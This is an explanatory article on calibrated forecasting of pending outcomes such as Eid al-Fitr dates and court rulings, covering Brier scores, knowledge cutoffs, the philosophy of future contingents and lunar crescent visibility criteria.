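# Calibrated answers about outcomes that a pending procedure will decide

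## Pending outcomes and what it means to be calibrated about them

A *pending outcome* is a date, ruling or result that a procedure will fix but has not fixed yet. In many countries, for example, no one can say for certain when Eid will fall until a religious authority announces a sighting of the new crescent moon, which determines when the month begins. Court rulings and committee votes are also pending until the court or committee acts. An AI model that answers a question about a pending outcome has to tell the asker that the matter is still open and say how likely each result is.

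### One question at three times

Eid al-Fitr is the festival at the end of Ramadan, the Muslim month of fasting. Islamic months last 29 or 30 days, and authorities that rely on moon sightings cannot confirm the length of Ramadan before its 29th day. *When is Eid al-Fitr 2026 in the UK?* (Javed, 2026), published on 23 February 2026, nearly a month ahead, gave British readers two pairs of dates: 19 or 20 March for those who follow Saudi Arabia's announcement, and 20 or 21 March for those who follow sightings in the UK. That far ahead, a good answer mostly explains what will settle the date, on which evening, and what follows in either case.

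By the evening of Tuesday 17 March, Saudi Arabia's Supreme Court had called on people to look for the crescent the next evening. The National (2026) had already quoted Ibrahim Al Jarwan, chairman of the Emirates Astronomical Society, who expected Eid on Friday 20 March because no crescent would be above the horizon on Wednesday in any Arab country. A good reply that Tuesday would have forecast that Eid would very probably fall on Friday and said that the court would announce the date on Wednesday evening.

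*Eid Al-Fitr to be celebrated on Friday in Saudi Arabia* (Arab News, 2026) reported the court's announcement, made on Wednesday evening, that Eid al-Fitr would fall on Friday. On Thursday morning, then, the right answer for Saudi Arabia was "tomorrow". Answering "very probably Friday" would have been a mistake that adjusting the probability could not fix, because the announcement was already available to look up and pass on.

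The *deciding body* is the court, committee or official whose announcement settles the outcome. In this case it is the court. The *status* is how far the procedure has got, and this is what changed between February and Thursday morning. It can be not scheduled, scheduled, under way, announced, or final with no further review. A *tentative date* is one that somebody has published as expected but the deciding body has not yet confirmed. For instance, in October 2026 *When is Ramadan 2027?* (Ata, 2026) gave 8 February 2027 as the expected start of the next Ramadan, subject to official confirmation, and 9 or 10 March for Eid. The Eid dates depend on the tentative start, so if a country begins the fast a day later, its expected Eid date moves to 10 or 11 March.

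Al Jarwan reasoned from a *proxy*, which is evidence about something the deciding body considers (here, whether anyone can see the moon) rather than about what it will announce. The announcement can contradict the proxy. In February 2026, Saudi authorities announced a sighting on an evening when nobody in Asia, Africa or Europe could have seen the crescent, according to an astronomer cited in Crellin's *Saudi Arabia sets Wednesday start to Ramadan 2026* (2026). Astronomers expected Morocco's Eid to fall on Saturday 21 March, according to ARY News' *Morocco makes Eid 2026 announcement* (2026), but the ministry in charge confirmed a sighting and chose Friday (Yabiladi, 2026). So even a forecaster with perfect knowledge of the moon has to estimate how often a given authority departs from the astronomy.

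### Three kinds of unknown

People use the same words, "I don't know", for three rather different situations.

Sometimes the fact already exists and the speaker doesn't know it. For example, a statistical office has published the US inflation rate for a past month, and a speaker who doesn't remember it can look it up. In such cases, a probability is at best a stopgap until the speaker can check the source.

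Some future outcomes, such as whether it rains tomorrow, don't depend on what anyone decides or announces. A forecaster can't look up the answer yet, but has plenty of evidence about the physical process and can improve by understanding that process better.

Sometimes an official act creates the outcome. Times of Oman's *Saudi Arabia, UAE to celebrate Eid Al Fitr on Friday* (2026) quotes the Saudi decision that "Friday is the day of the Blessed Eid Al Fitr". That decision made Friday the festival in the kingdom, and would have done so even if every astronomer had disagreed about the moon. Before such an act, the forecaster has to predict how people will follow a procedure, given their rules, habits and room for discretion.

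A single question often contains all of these. An astronomer can calculate today where the moon will be on a given evening, but cloud over the observers is weather, and the announcement is an act. A question can also change from one kind to another. Once the deciding body announces its decision, the outcome is an existing fact, and a person who missed the news is merely uninformed. This matters a great deal for AI models, because their information usually stops some months before the conversation.

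### What can still be open

Both the result of a pending procedure and the date of the decision can be unknown. For Ramadan, the result is whether the month lasts 29 or 30 days. The calendar fixes the evening of the decision, though that evening differs between countries. Oman was still waiting to decide on Thursday 19 March when its neighbours had already announced their decisions. Courts and committees may give much less notice, and then the date needs its own estimate.

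It may also be unclear whose decision applies to the person asking. Two Muslims in the same British street can follow different authorities and celebrate on different days, and Javed's four dates reflect that. Singapore's Mufti, the country's senior Islamic jurist, set Eid for Saturday 21 March, a day after Saudi Arabia. MUIS's *Announcement by Mufti for the month of Syawal 1447H/2026 for Singapore* (2026) explains that the crescent stood too low that evening to meet the criteria that a group of countries in the region had agreed. A model that replies "Friday" without asking or stating where may give a date that doesn't apply to the person who asked.

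Finally, the decision may not last, especially where an appeal or a review is possible. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, suspended access to two of them on 12 June 2026 to comply with export controls from the US Department of Commerce. The Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day. The dates come from Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), a published copy of the standing instructions it gives one of its models. Someone who asked on 20 June whether the models were available deserved a plain "no", along with a warning that officials could lift the controls.

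### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster is well *calibrated* when their stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, about 70% of the events they call 70% likely should occur. Calibration describes a whole set of answers, so a single answer of "70%" followed by the less likely result doesn't show that the forecaster is poorly calibrated.

The usual measure for a set of such forecasts goes back to the US Weather Bureau. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that would not tempt forecasters to say something other than what they believed. The *Brier score* is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the result:

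BS = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here n is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability given to the event on occasion i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better. Brier added up the squared differences for both rain and no rain, which doubles the score for a yes-or-no question. *A Brief on Brier Scores*, from the University of Virginia Library, gives the single version above, and the numbers below use it.

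The score discourages hedging and bluffing. Brier wrote that a forecaster who tries to win with only zeros and ones, without the skill to justify them, "is fooling nobody but himself". Suppose a forecaster believes the chance is q but states p. The expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², or (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster can't control the last term, and the first is smallest when p equals q, so the best policy is to state one's actual belief.

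His example has ten forecasts, with rain on three occasions. If a forecaster says 30% every time, the gap between forecast and outcome is 0.7 on the three wet occasions, which squares to 0.49, and 0.3 on the seven dry ones, which squares to 0.09. The average squared gap is (3 × 0.49 + 7 × 0.09) / 10 = 0.21.

| Stated chance of rain | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 0% every time | 0.30 |
| 50% every time | 0.25 |
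| 20% every time | 0.22 |
| 30% every time | 0.21 |
| The actual forecaster's varying figures | 0.095 |
| 100% before each wet spell, 0% before each dry one | 0 |

The 30% in this example is the *base rate*, or how often an outcome has occurred in comparable past cases. It scores better than any other constant forecast, including "no rain" every day, which would have been right seven times out of ten. It is also perfectly calibrated, since it rained on 30% of the occasions with a 30% forecast. But because it is the same every day, it doesn't help someone deciding whether to take an umbrella tell one day from another. The actual forecaster, who varied the figure from case to case, cut the score by more than half.

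Statisticians quantify this by splitting the score into three parts: a penalty for miscalibration, a credit for telling cases apart, and a term for the difficulty of the questions, which no forecaster can influence. For the constant 30% forecast, the penalty and the credit are both zero, so the whole score of 0.21 (0.3 × 0.7) comes from difficulty. The actual forecaster's credit exceeded the penalty by 0.115. Forecasters can also tell cases apart but be miscalibrated. In a longer series of 85 rain forecasts, Brier found that rain came more often when forecasters gave it a higher probability, but the frequencies did not match the probabilities, so the forecasters needed to adjust their probabilities.

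The date of Eid also shows that a calibrated answer can be uninformative. Twelve Islamic months add up to 354 or 355 days, so months of 29 and 30 days are about equally common. A model could therefore give each length of Ramadan a 50% chance every year and stay roughly calibrated. In March 2026, that would have been a poor answer for a private-sector worker in the United Arab Emirates, whose holiday ran to Saturday if Ramadan had 29 days and to Sunday if it had 30. Astronomers had good reason to expect 30.

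Base rates also make scores hard to compare across subjects. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) assembled 2,226 dated facts about the US economy to test language models. These include monthly outcomes for the Federal Reserve's target interest rate, for which "unchanged" was correct in 78% of months. A forecaster who said "78% unchanged" every month would get a Brier score of about 0.17. That looks better than the 0.21 for always forecasting a 30% chance of rain, but it takes just as little insight. NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, therefore warns against comparing Brier scores from different samples and measures skill as the improvement over a standard forecast such as the base rate. By that measure, Brier's forecaster improved on the constant 30% forecast by about 55%, and anyone who only repeats the base rate scores zero.

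The 78% figure covers every month from 1999 to September 2026, but the Fed's committee has only eight scheduled meetings a year, so many of those months had no meeting. The share per scheduled meeting would be closer to two thirds. Forecasters have to choose which past cases are comparable, and one asked about next week's meeting should count meetings rather than months.

Calibration can't be checked without agreement on what happened. *Resolution criteria* are the written rule for which announcement, by whom and by when, counts as the answer to a forecasting question. "Eid al-Fitr 2026 falls on 20 March" was true under the Saudi court's announcement and false under the Singapore Mufti's. Economic figures raise a similar problem because statisticians revise them, so Qian and colleagues scored each answer against the first published value. Resolution criteria also matter in a *prediction market*,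 an exchange where contracts pay out if an event happens, so that one can read the prices, with care, as probabilities. A price is an estimate for the contract as written, so it applies to a different question if the contract names a different body or deadline from the one the asker has in mind.

### Today's date and the present status

A model's *knowledge cutoff* is the date its training data ends. It can get information about later events only from a search or from someone in the conversation. Developers sometimes give more than one date. Anthropic lists both the end of the training data and an earlier "reliable" cutoff, up to which the model's knowledge is most extensive. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the training data ends in July 2025 and the reliable cutoff is January 2025. Training data is thin for the period just before a cutoff, and may well include the article announcing a hearing but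 nothing about its result.

Stated cutoffs can also mislead. Qian and colleagues asked models for values month by month and looked for the point where accuracy fell to chance. For Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, that point came in mid-2021, although its stated cutoff was December 2023. The model still claimed to know values until early 2023. GPT-5 instead underestimated its knowledge, picking the right value for 76% of the harder facts but claiming to know only 38% of them when asked. These results come from 2024 and 2025 models answering multiple-choice questions about economic data, so the figures may not apply to newer systems, but they are a reason to distrust a model's own account of where its knowledge ends.

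*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained to follow instructions place the present within a year of their training cutoff unless told otherwise. The researchers asked models for the year outright, and also gave them fragments such as "In 2026 there" to see whether they continued in the past tense or in the present or future. Writing a different year into the instructions of a small model trained to use them changed the stated year correctly for 94.6% of the target years, but moved the switch in tense to the right year for only 1.7%. Some larger open models did better, the best reaching 53.3%. The test is artificial, and a full conversation gives a model many more cues. But tense conveys whether a court *will rule* or *has ruled*, so a model could state today's date correctly and still write about a decided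 case as though it were pending.

Some developers give the model the current date. Claude's web and mobile apps do so at the start of every conversation, according to Anthropic's *System prompts*, but those prompts do not apply to products that other companies build on the API. The Claude Opus 5 instructions of 9 November 2026 put the model's reliable cutoff at the end of May and tell it that it often "can't know either way" about later events. Many outcomes that were pending at the cutoff could have been decided in the more than five months between those dates.

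A model has to establish whether an outcome is still pending before estimating it. Asked "When is Eid?" in December 2026, a model that answers as if it were early 2025 will give the date of a festival that is long over, even if its astronomy is correct. It needs today's date to work out which Eid the asker means, then the asker's country or community to identify who decides the date, and then the status of that decision, which it should search for if it can. If it can't search, it should treat the status as uncertain. For a case that was before a court in May, answering "70% for the appellant" in December assumes that the judges have not yet ruled, which may be false. A better answer gives the position as of May, warns that the court may have ruled since, says where to check, and offers the 70% only on the condition that the court has not yet decided.

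## Theory: what there is to know before the decision is made

Before a court rules, a forecaster might say "the court will allow the appeal" or "there is a 70% chance that the court will allow the appeal". Philosophers have disagreed since Aristotle about whether a statement like the first can be true while the judges could still decide either way. Lawyers also disagree about whether the law is anything more than a forecast of what courts will do. The philosophers' dispute makes little difference to the probability a forecaster should give, but the lawyers' dispute affects which question the forecaster is answering.

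### The sea battle

In *On Interpretation*, Aristotle imagined one person who says that an event will take place and another who denies it. His example was a sea battle tomorrow. If every statement is either true or false, one of them is already right. But if it is already true that there will be a battle, he reasoned, the battle can't fail to happen, and if it is already false, the battle can't happen. The same would hold for every event, whether or not anyone had predicted it, so everything would happen by necessity and nobody would have reason to deliberate about what to do.

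Aristotle rejected this conclusion because people affect the future by deliberating and acting. He held that there must either be a battle tomorrow or not be one, but that neither result is necessary by itself. He thought one of the two predictions may be more likely than the other, but it "cannot be either actually true or actually false". Scholars still argue about what he meant. On a standard reading, neither prediction is true or false yet.

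Medieval logicians based a tighter argument on the premise that the past cannot be changed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Future Contingents* sets out Richard of Lavenham's version, from around 1380. Applied to a court, the argument starts by supposing that the court will allow an appeal tomorrow. Then it was true yesterday that the court would allow it in two days. Nobody can now change what was true yesterday, so nobody, including the judges, can now stop the court from allowing the appeal. The same reasoning applies if the court will dismiss it.

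Lavenham saw four possible responses to the argument that the future is fixed. One can accept the conclusion. One can deny that, if the court allows the appeal, it was always true that it would. One can deny that either "it will" or "it won't" has to be true beforehand. Or one can deny that every truth about the past is now beyond anyone's control. Lavenham chose the last, following William of Ockham, so he could say that one result is already the true one although the judges remain free to choose the other.

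### True already, or not yet

Modern logicians often picture the possibilities as a tree. Saul Kripke suggested this idea to the logician Arthur Prior in a 1958 letter. The trunk is the past, and each branch is one way things could continue. On some branches the court allows the appeal, on others it dismisses it, and on others the parties settle first.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Future Contingents* surveys philosophers' responses to this picture. Jan Łukasiewicz gave statements about the open future a third truth value, "indeterminate". In his logic, "either there will be a sea battle tomorrow or there won't" also comes out indeterminate, which is implausible. Richmond Thomason avoided that result by calling a statement true if it holds on every branch, false if it fails on every branch, and neither if the branches differ. "There will be a battle or there won't" holds on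 every branch, so it is true now, even though neither half is.

Ockham's modern followers think that one of the branches will actually happen, so a prediction is already true or false, and people don't know which. This fits how people talk. If a friend says during a race that your horse will win, you hope the friend is right, which is different from hoping that the win is inevitable. If the horse does win, you say the friend *was* right. It is hard to explain, though, how the other branches can still be possible if one branch is already the actual future. A few philosophers take "will" to mean "will inevitably", which makes both "there will be a battle" and "there won't be a battle" false when neither outcome is inevitable.

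| View | "The court will allow the appeal" | "There is a 70% chance that the court will allow the appeal" |
|---|---|---|
| Not true or false yet | Neither true nor false while both results are possible | Can be true now as a statement about the possibilities, but can't mean 70% confidence that the prediction is already true |
| Already true or false, but unknown | True now if the court goes on to allow the appeal | Can express 70% confidence in something that is already true or false |
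| False while the matter is open | False now, even if the court goes on to allow the appeal | Can be true as a statement about the possibilities, but can't mean 70% confidence that the prediction is already true |

Anyone who denies that the prediction can be true yet faces a problem that the right-hand column doesn't show. Williams (2008), in *Aristotelian indeterminacy and the open future*, measured the inaccuracy of a belief as the gap between the degree of belief and the truth value, counting 1 for a true statement and 0 for anything else. The Brier score is similar, but it uses the eventual outcome, such as whether it rained, instead of the truth value at the time of the belief. If neither "the court will allow the appeal" nor its negation is true now, a person minimises the gap by giving both a probability of zero, but must still be certain that the court either will or won't allow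 it.

Such a person can't make sensible bets either. Most people would pay far less for a bet that a fair coin will land heads ten times in a row than for a bet that it will land tails at least once. To someone with zero confidence in both outcomes, both bets have an expected value of zero. Williams concluded that if statements about the future are indeterminate, philosophers need a different account of indeterminacy. Cariani and Santorio, in *Selection Function Semantics for Will*, set a similar requirement for any theory of the word "will". If Cynthia chooses between two caps by tossing a coin, the theory must allow that it is reasonable to be 50% confident that she will wear a particular one tomorrow.

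One solution is to separate what is true from what is reasonable to believe. In *Credible Futures*, Iacona and Iaquinto (2021) give each branch a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. The credibility of a prediction is the total weight of the branches on which it comes true. They prefer Ockham's account of truth, but their measure works with any of the accounts in the table. A "70% chance" that the court allows the appeal means that the branches where it does so carry 70% of the weight. The branches represent what could happen as far as the forecaster knows, so the figure still makes sense if the judges have already voted in private but not yet announced the result.

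A prediction can be reasonable and turn out false, or come true without having been reasonable. Someone with a full larder can reasonably predict that they will have breakfast, even if an earthquake then prevents it. A model that says flatly "the court will allow the appeal" and turns out to be right may have had no better grounds than a coin toss. Strong evidence justifies a flat "will". In the encyclopedia's examples, people can properly say that the sun will rise tomorrow, but not that exactly 3,245 pigeons will walk in Piazza San Marco. Philosophers on every side have to account for that difference.

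### Holmes's prophecies and Hart's scorer

In *The Path of the Law* (1897), the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes argued that lawyers are in the business of prediction. People pay for legal advice because courts can call on the power of the state, and they want to know when it will be used against them. Holmes recommended looking at the law as a "bad man" would, who has no interest in moral principles but wants to know what the courts of Massachusetts or England are likely to do. By "the law" Holmes meant "the prophecies of what the courts will do in fact". He saw a duty to keep a contract as a prediction that you must pay damages if you break it. He also held that a contract can bind people to something neither of them meant. In his example, a contract to deliver a lecture gives no date. One party thinks it means within a week, and the other thinks it means whenever he is ready. The court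 rules that it means within a reasonable time, and both are bound by that.

Holmes also warned that logic alone won't produce these predictions. He thought the deductions in judges' opinions rest on a judgment about which competing interests matter more, often one the judge hasn't put into words. For instance, a judge can always read an unstated condition into a contract, but does so because of some belief about how a community or class of people behaves, or some opinion about policy.

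The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied to this way of thinking in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). He describes a game in which the players first keep score themselves by applying the scoring rule, and mostly agree. Then they appoint a scorer whose rulings are final. After that, the score is whatever the scorer says it is, in the sense that nobody can successfully challenge it. But the scoring rule hasn't changed, and the scorer has a duty to apply it. If a drunk or careless scorer records a run when the batsman never moved, the run counts, but the scorer has still made a mistake.

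If the only rule were that the scorer decides, people would be playing a different game, which Hart calls "scorer's discretion". A player who states the score in that game can only be predicting what the scorer will say. In the ordinary game, the player and the scorer both apply the scoring rule, though only the scorer has official authority, so it would be absurd to call the player's statement a failed prediction when the scorer disagrees. Holmes's definition would not help a judge work out what the law requires, because the judge would only be forecasting their own ruling.

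Hart conceded that rules have an "open texture", meaning that they always leave some cases unclear. In those cases, he wrote, "individuals can only predict how courts will decide". *Hart on Judicial Discretion* reads him as accepting that judges have some discretion but denying that it turns their work into scorer's discretion. The amount of discretion may vary between areas of law, and *The Predictable Court* (Stiglitz, 2026) treats difficulty in forecasting an area's cases as a possible sign that judges have more discretion there.

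A forecaster has to distinguish what the rules require from what the deciding body will say. Suppose a tenant asks whether the landlord can keep the deposit. "No, the law doesn't allow it" applies the rules, while "The tribunal will probably order him to return it" is a forecast. If the tribunal sides with the landlord, the reading of the law may still have been correct. The tribunal may have believed the landlord's account of the damage, misread the statute, or taken a different view of an unclear phrase. A model that is very confident about the law therefore shouldn't be equally confident about the ruling, and it should make clear which of the two it is describing.

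The same is true of the disputed Saudi crescent sighting of February 2026. The announcement set the start of the fast whether or not the astronomer was right about the crescent.

### From the proxy to the announcement

Forecasters can combine evidence about the proxy with evidence about the deciding body. Write A for the announcement and S₁, S₂ and so on for the possible states of the proxy, chosen so that exactly one of them holds. If the announcement comes, it comes together with one of those states, so its probability is the sum of the probabilities of the combinations. The probability of each combination is the chance of the state times the chance of the announcement given that state:

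P(A) = Σ P(Sᵢ) × P(A | Sᵢ)

This is the *law of total probability*. In an example with invented figures, an authority may announce tonight that a new month starts tomorrow.

| State of the sky | Chance of this state | Chance of the announcement in this state | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can see the crescent | 60% | 98% | 58.8% |
| Cloud hides the crescent | 25% | 50% | 12.5% |
| The crescent is too thin or low to see | 15% | 10% | 1.5% |
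| Total | 100% | | 72.8% |

The forecast is about 73%. Using only the chance that people could see the crescent would have given 60%. Better astronomy and weather forecasts improve the first column, but the second has to come from the authority's rules and past announcements. If an astronomer establishes that the crescent will be too low to see, the forecast falls to 10%, because this authority still announces a sighting on one such evening in ten.

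The merits of a legal case can also serve as the proxy. Suppose a lawyer is 90% sure that the law favours the tenant, and thinks that tribunals find for the tenant in 85% of cases where the law is on the tenant's side and 20% of cases where it isn't. The forecast that the tenant will win should then be 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 78.5%.

The list of possible results has to include those in which the deciding body makes no decision. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a court rules on an appeal this term, a 12% chance that the parties settle first and an 8% chance that the court puts the case off. If the court does rule, there is a 70% chance that it allows the appeal. Then the chance that it allows the appeal this term is 0.8 × 0.7 = 56%, the chance that it dismisses the appeal is 24%, and the chance of no ruling is 20%. Both 70% and 56% are correct, but the 70% applies only if the court rules,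 and a client who hears only that figure will probably take it as the overall chance of winning.

Plaintiffs' win rate can be much lower across all cases than among those that end in a win or a loss. *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (Lera, Firouzi and colleagues, 2026) uses a sample of 102,721 American civil cases, of which plaintiffs won 22%, lost 44% and settled 34%. Plaintiffs therefore won a third of the cases that did not settle.

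How to count a postponement depends on the resolution criteria. If a committee puts off its vote until July, the claim "the committee will approve the plan by 30 June" is false, but "the committee will approve the plan when it votes" is still open. The forecaster should change the probability of the second claim only if the delay is a sign of how members will vote.

### When the decision has not come

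Each day without a ruling is also evidence. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the court will rule this term, spread evenly over the ten days on which it issues decisions, and a 10% chance that it won't. Each decision day initially has a 9% chance of bringing the ruling.

Now suppose four decision days pass without the ruling. Those days held 36% of the probability. The remaining 64% consists of 54% for the six days left and 10% for no ruling this term. The forecaster divides each by 0.64 so that they add up to 100% again. The chance of a ruling on the next decision day is now 0.09/0.64, or about 14%, and the chance of no ruling this term is 0.10/0.64, or about 16%.

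| Decision days without the ruling | Chance for the next decision day | Chance of a ruling this term | Chance of no ruling this term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 90% | 10% |
| 2 | 11% | 88% | 12% |
| 4 | 14% | 84% | 16% |
| 6 | 20% | 78% | 22% |
| 8 | 32% | 64% | 36% |
| 9 | 47% | 47% | 53% |

As days pass without a ruling, the chance of one the next day goes up while the chance of one this term goes down. *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) describes the same pattern in searches for a lost object and notes that people find it counterintuitive. After nine days without a ruling, it is slightly more likely than not that none will come this term, so someone who still gives 90% is far too confident. The reasoning that a ruling must be about to arrive, because it was 90% likely and hasn't come yet, is roughly right only about the next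 day.

These figures depend on spreading the chance of a ruling evenly over the days. Stiglitz notes that the US Supreme Court tends to decide its biggest and most controversial cases at the end of its term, so a forecaster learns little about such a case from silence early in the term. If the first four days had each had only a 2% chance of a ruling, with 82% spread over the last six, four days without a ruling would raise the chance of no ruling only from 10% to about 11%.

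A wait can also be evidence about the result. Suppose a forecaster initially gives an appeal a 50% chance of success, and knows from past cases that the court issues 60% of dismissals by this point but only 30% of decisions to allow an appeal. If the appeal is still pending, its chance of success is now 0.5 × 0.7 / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4), or about 64%. If the court takes equally long over both kinds of decision, the wait is no evidence either way.

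All of this assumes that the forecaster has checked that no ruling came. A model that can't search hasn't checked, so after four decision days in the even-spread example, it should allow a 36% chance that the court has already ruled and should not raise its estimate for the next day to 14%.

### Why a forecast should not drift

A calibrated forecaster will often change a probability as news arrives, but shouldn't be able to predict which way it will move on average. This follows from the law of total probability, P(A) = Σᵢ P(A | Sᵢ) P(Sᵢ). Let the states Sᵢ be the different things the forecaster might learn by tomorrow. Then P(A | Sᵢ) is tomorrow's forecast if the news is Sᵢ, and the sum is the average of tomorrow's possible forecasts, weighted by how likely each one is. That average equals P(A), today's forecast. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a *martingale*.

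In the timing example, the forecast for a ruling this term starts at 90%. The ruling has a 9% chance of coming on the first decision day, which would raise the forecast to 100%. If it doesn't come that day, which has a 91% chance, the forecast falls to 0.81/0.91, or about 89%. The average forecast after the first day is therefore 0.09 × 1 + 0.91 × 0.89, which is 90% again. The forecaster can expect a small fall on most days, balanced exactly by the small chance of a large rise.

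Iacona and Iaquinto give the example of a forecast that puts the chance of rain on Wednesday at 50% on Monday and 90% on Tuesday. The change is fine if Monday's forecaster thought the figure was just as likely to drop to 10%. But a forecaster who already knew that Tuesday's figure would be 90% should have said 90% on Monday.

If forecasts drift in a predictable direction as a decision approaches, the forecaster is ignoring or misreading some of the available information. Suppose someone forecasts 100 committee votes and gives approval an average probability of 60% a month before each vote and 80% the day before. Approvals can't make up both 60% and 80% of the same 100 votes, so at least one set of forecasts is miscalibrated. If about 80 of the committees approve, the early forecasts were too low, perhaps because the forecaster stayed close to 50% and neglected how often committees approve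 what comes before them. If about 60 approve, the forecaster became too confident as the votes approached. Checking for drift can expose a problem before any of the results are in. It works best with many unrelated questions, since a single surprise, such as a change of government, could move a whole group of forecasts in the same direction through no fault of the forecaster.

The check has to include the questions that have already closed. Among appeals still pending after nine decision days, the forecast of a ruling this term would have fallen from 90% to 47% every time. That would look like a serious bias only because the sample leaves out every case in which the ruling came and the forecast went to 100%.

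## The record of moon-sighting announcements

Saudi Arabia announces the start of Ramadan and the date of Eid every year. Researchers have compared announcements going back to 1961 with astronomical calculations of what was in the sky on the evening of each decision. The moon's visibility is a poor predictor of what the Saudi authorities will announce. A calendar that the government calculates years in advance is a much better predictor, and from 2019 to 2025 it matched the announced day every time for the three most important months.

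### Twenty-nine days or thirty

Islamic months last 29 or 30 days because the moon takes about 29.5 days to go from one new moon to the next. Where an authority relies on sightings, observers look for the crescent after sunset on the 29th. If the authority accepts a sighting, the new month starts the next day. Otherwise, the old month gets a thirtieth day, and the new one then starts whether or not anyone sees the crescent. A country that starts Ramadan a day early therefore also looks for the next crescent and reaches the thirtieth day a day early.

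The Saudi procedure sets the date to look for the new crescent by counting from the start of the previous month. Okaz (2026), a Saudi newspaper, printed the Supreme Court's call to look for the Ramadan crescent. The court cited its earlier decision that the month before Ramadan had begun on 20 January, which made Tuesday 17 February the 29th. According to Al Arabiya's *Ramadan 2026* (2026), the court issued the call two days ahead and asked anyone who saw the crescent, with the naked eye or through binoculars, to testify at the nearest court. It also invited capable observers to join the regional committees. Arab News' *Supreme Court calls on Muslims in Saudi Arabia* reported that the fast would start on Wednesday if the crescent was sighted and on Thursday otherwise.

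On the evening of the sighting, the committees gather at high points around the country (Borbon, 2026, *Eid Al Fitr 2026*). Local courts pass the testimony to a crescent department in the Supreme Court, which reviews it and issues a numbered decision. Okaz (2025) printed decision number 196, from June 2025. The announcement follows the same evening and in practice is final. In March 2025, rumours spread that Saudi Arabia had admitted declaring Eid a day early, but The New Arab's *Did Saudi Arabia announce the start of Eid al-Fitr* (2025) found no official statement admitting this.

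According to Utrecht University's website on the Saudi calendar, the government has had official sighting committees since 1998 or 1999, but the religious authorities also accept testimony from less experienced people. The authorities have sometimes announced a sighting on an evening when no official committee saw the crescent.

Other countries decide in different ways. Turkey uses calculation, and Sahar (2025) explains in *The Ongoing Debate on the Umm al-Qura Calendar* that under its criteria a month begins everywhere once the crescent stands at least 5° above the horizon and 8° from the sun somewhere on Earth before midnight Greenwich time. Morocco relies on its own observers. Kasraoui (2026) reports in *Impossible Moon* that it has at least 270 official observation points and more than 2,300 participants, besides army units, and that officials check the reports against astronomical calculations.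 Many countries adopt the Saudi date. In a tally Sahar cites for the month of pilgrimage in 2025, 47 countries followed the Saudi announcement, 48 did their own sighting and 12 calculated or used the Turkish criteria.

### From the moon's position to a class of visibility

*Conjunction* is the moment when the moon passes the sun in the sky, and almanacs list its time to the minute. No crescent is visible then because the moon's lit side faces away from Earth. Afterwards the moon moves away from the sun by about half a degree an hour. Astronomers call the angle between them the *elongation*, and the moon's height above the horizon its *altitude*. They can also compute how long after sunset the moon will set, which limits the time observers have to look for the crescent.

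A moon that is past conjunction and still up after sunset may be too thin to see. Below a certain elongation, known as the Danjon limit, observers with ordinary instruments find no crescent. Odeh (2005), in *New criterion for lunar crescent visibility*, used 737 observations to put the limit at 6.4°. The moon usually takes more than half a day after conjunction to reach that elongation.

Above the limit, visibility depends mostly on how wide the crescent is and how dark the sky around it has become. Yallop (1997), in *A Method for Predicting the First Sighting of the New Crescent Moon*, combined the two in a single number:

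q = (ARCV − (11.8371 − 6.3226W + 0.7319W² − 0.1018W³)) / 10

ARCV, the *arc of vision*, is the difference in altitude between the moon and sun in degrees, and W is the width of the crescent in arcminutes (sixtieths of a degree). The inner bracket is roughly the arc of vision an observer needs to see a crescent of that width, and it decreases as the crescent gets wider. For a crescent half an arcminute wide, it is about 8.8°, so q is about +0.32 if the moon is 12° higher than the sun and about −0.18 if it is 7° higher. Yallop evaluated q at the best time for looking, four ninths of the way from sunset to moonset.

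He set the boundaries between his classes from nearly 300 attempts to see the crescent, successful or not. Utrecht University's *Global Lunar Crescent Visibility Maps Based on the Yallop Algorithm* lists them:

| Class | q | What an observer can expect |
|---|---|---|
| A | above +0.216 | Easy to see with the naked eye |
| B | −0.014 to +0.216 | Visible to the naked eye in perfect conditions |
| C | −0.160 to −0.014 | Optical aid needed to find it, then perhaps the naked eye |
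| D | −0.232 to −0.160 | Visible only through binoculars or a telescope |
| E | −0.293 to −0.232 | Not visible through an ordinary telescope |
| F | below −0.293 | Below the Danjon limit |

Odeh's criterion uses the same two quantities. The maps from his observatory in Abu Dhabi use similar coloured zones, ranging from places where the moon can be seen with the naked eye to places where it has already set.

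The middle classes leave room for doubt. Haze, altitude and the observer's experience all affect whether the crescent is seen, and very clear desert air occasionally allows a sighting outside the predicted zone. *A transient event in AD 775 reported by al-Tabari* (2014), a paper on dating a medieval report, allows that some 15% of claimed sightings can be wrong even when the observers are experienced. Astronomers keep refining the criteria. *Analysis of Observations of Earliest Visibility of the Lunar Crescent* (Alrefay, Alsaab and colleagues, 2018) tested them on 545 observations by trained astronomers in Saudi Arabia, and *When Astronomy Meets AI* (2025) presents a machine-learning model evaluated on 13 years of observations from Morocco. This work helps most with borderline evenings, and neither of the evenings that decided the Saudi dates in 2026 was borderline.

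### Ramadan and Eid in 2026

On 17 February, conjunction came at 3:01 p.m. Saudi time, a little over three hours before sunset in Mecca. Britain's Nautical Almanac Office, in its *Summary for the New Crescent Moon in February 2026*, listed the crescent as "Not Visible" at Mecca that evening and easily visible the next. The office considered a naked-eye sighting unlikely anywhere in the world on the 17th.

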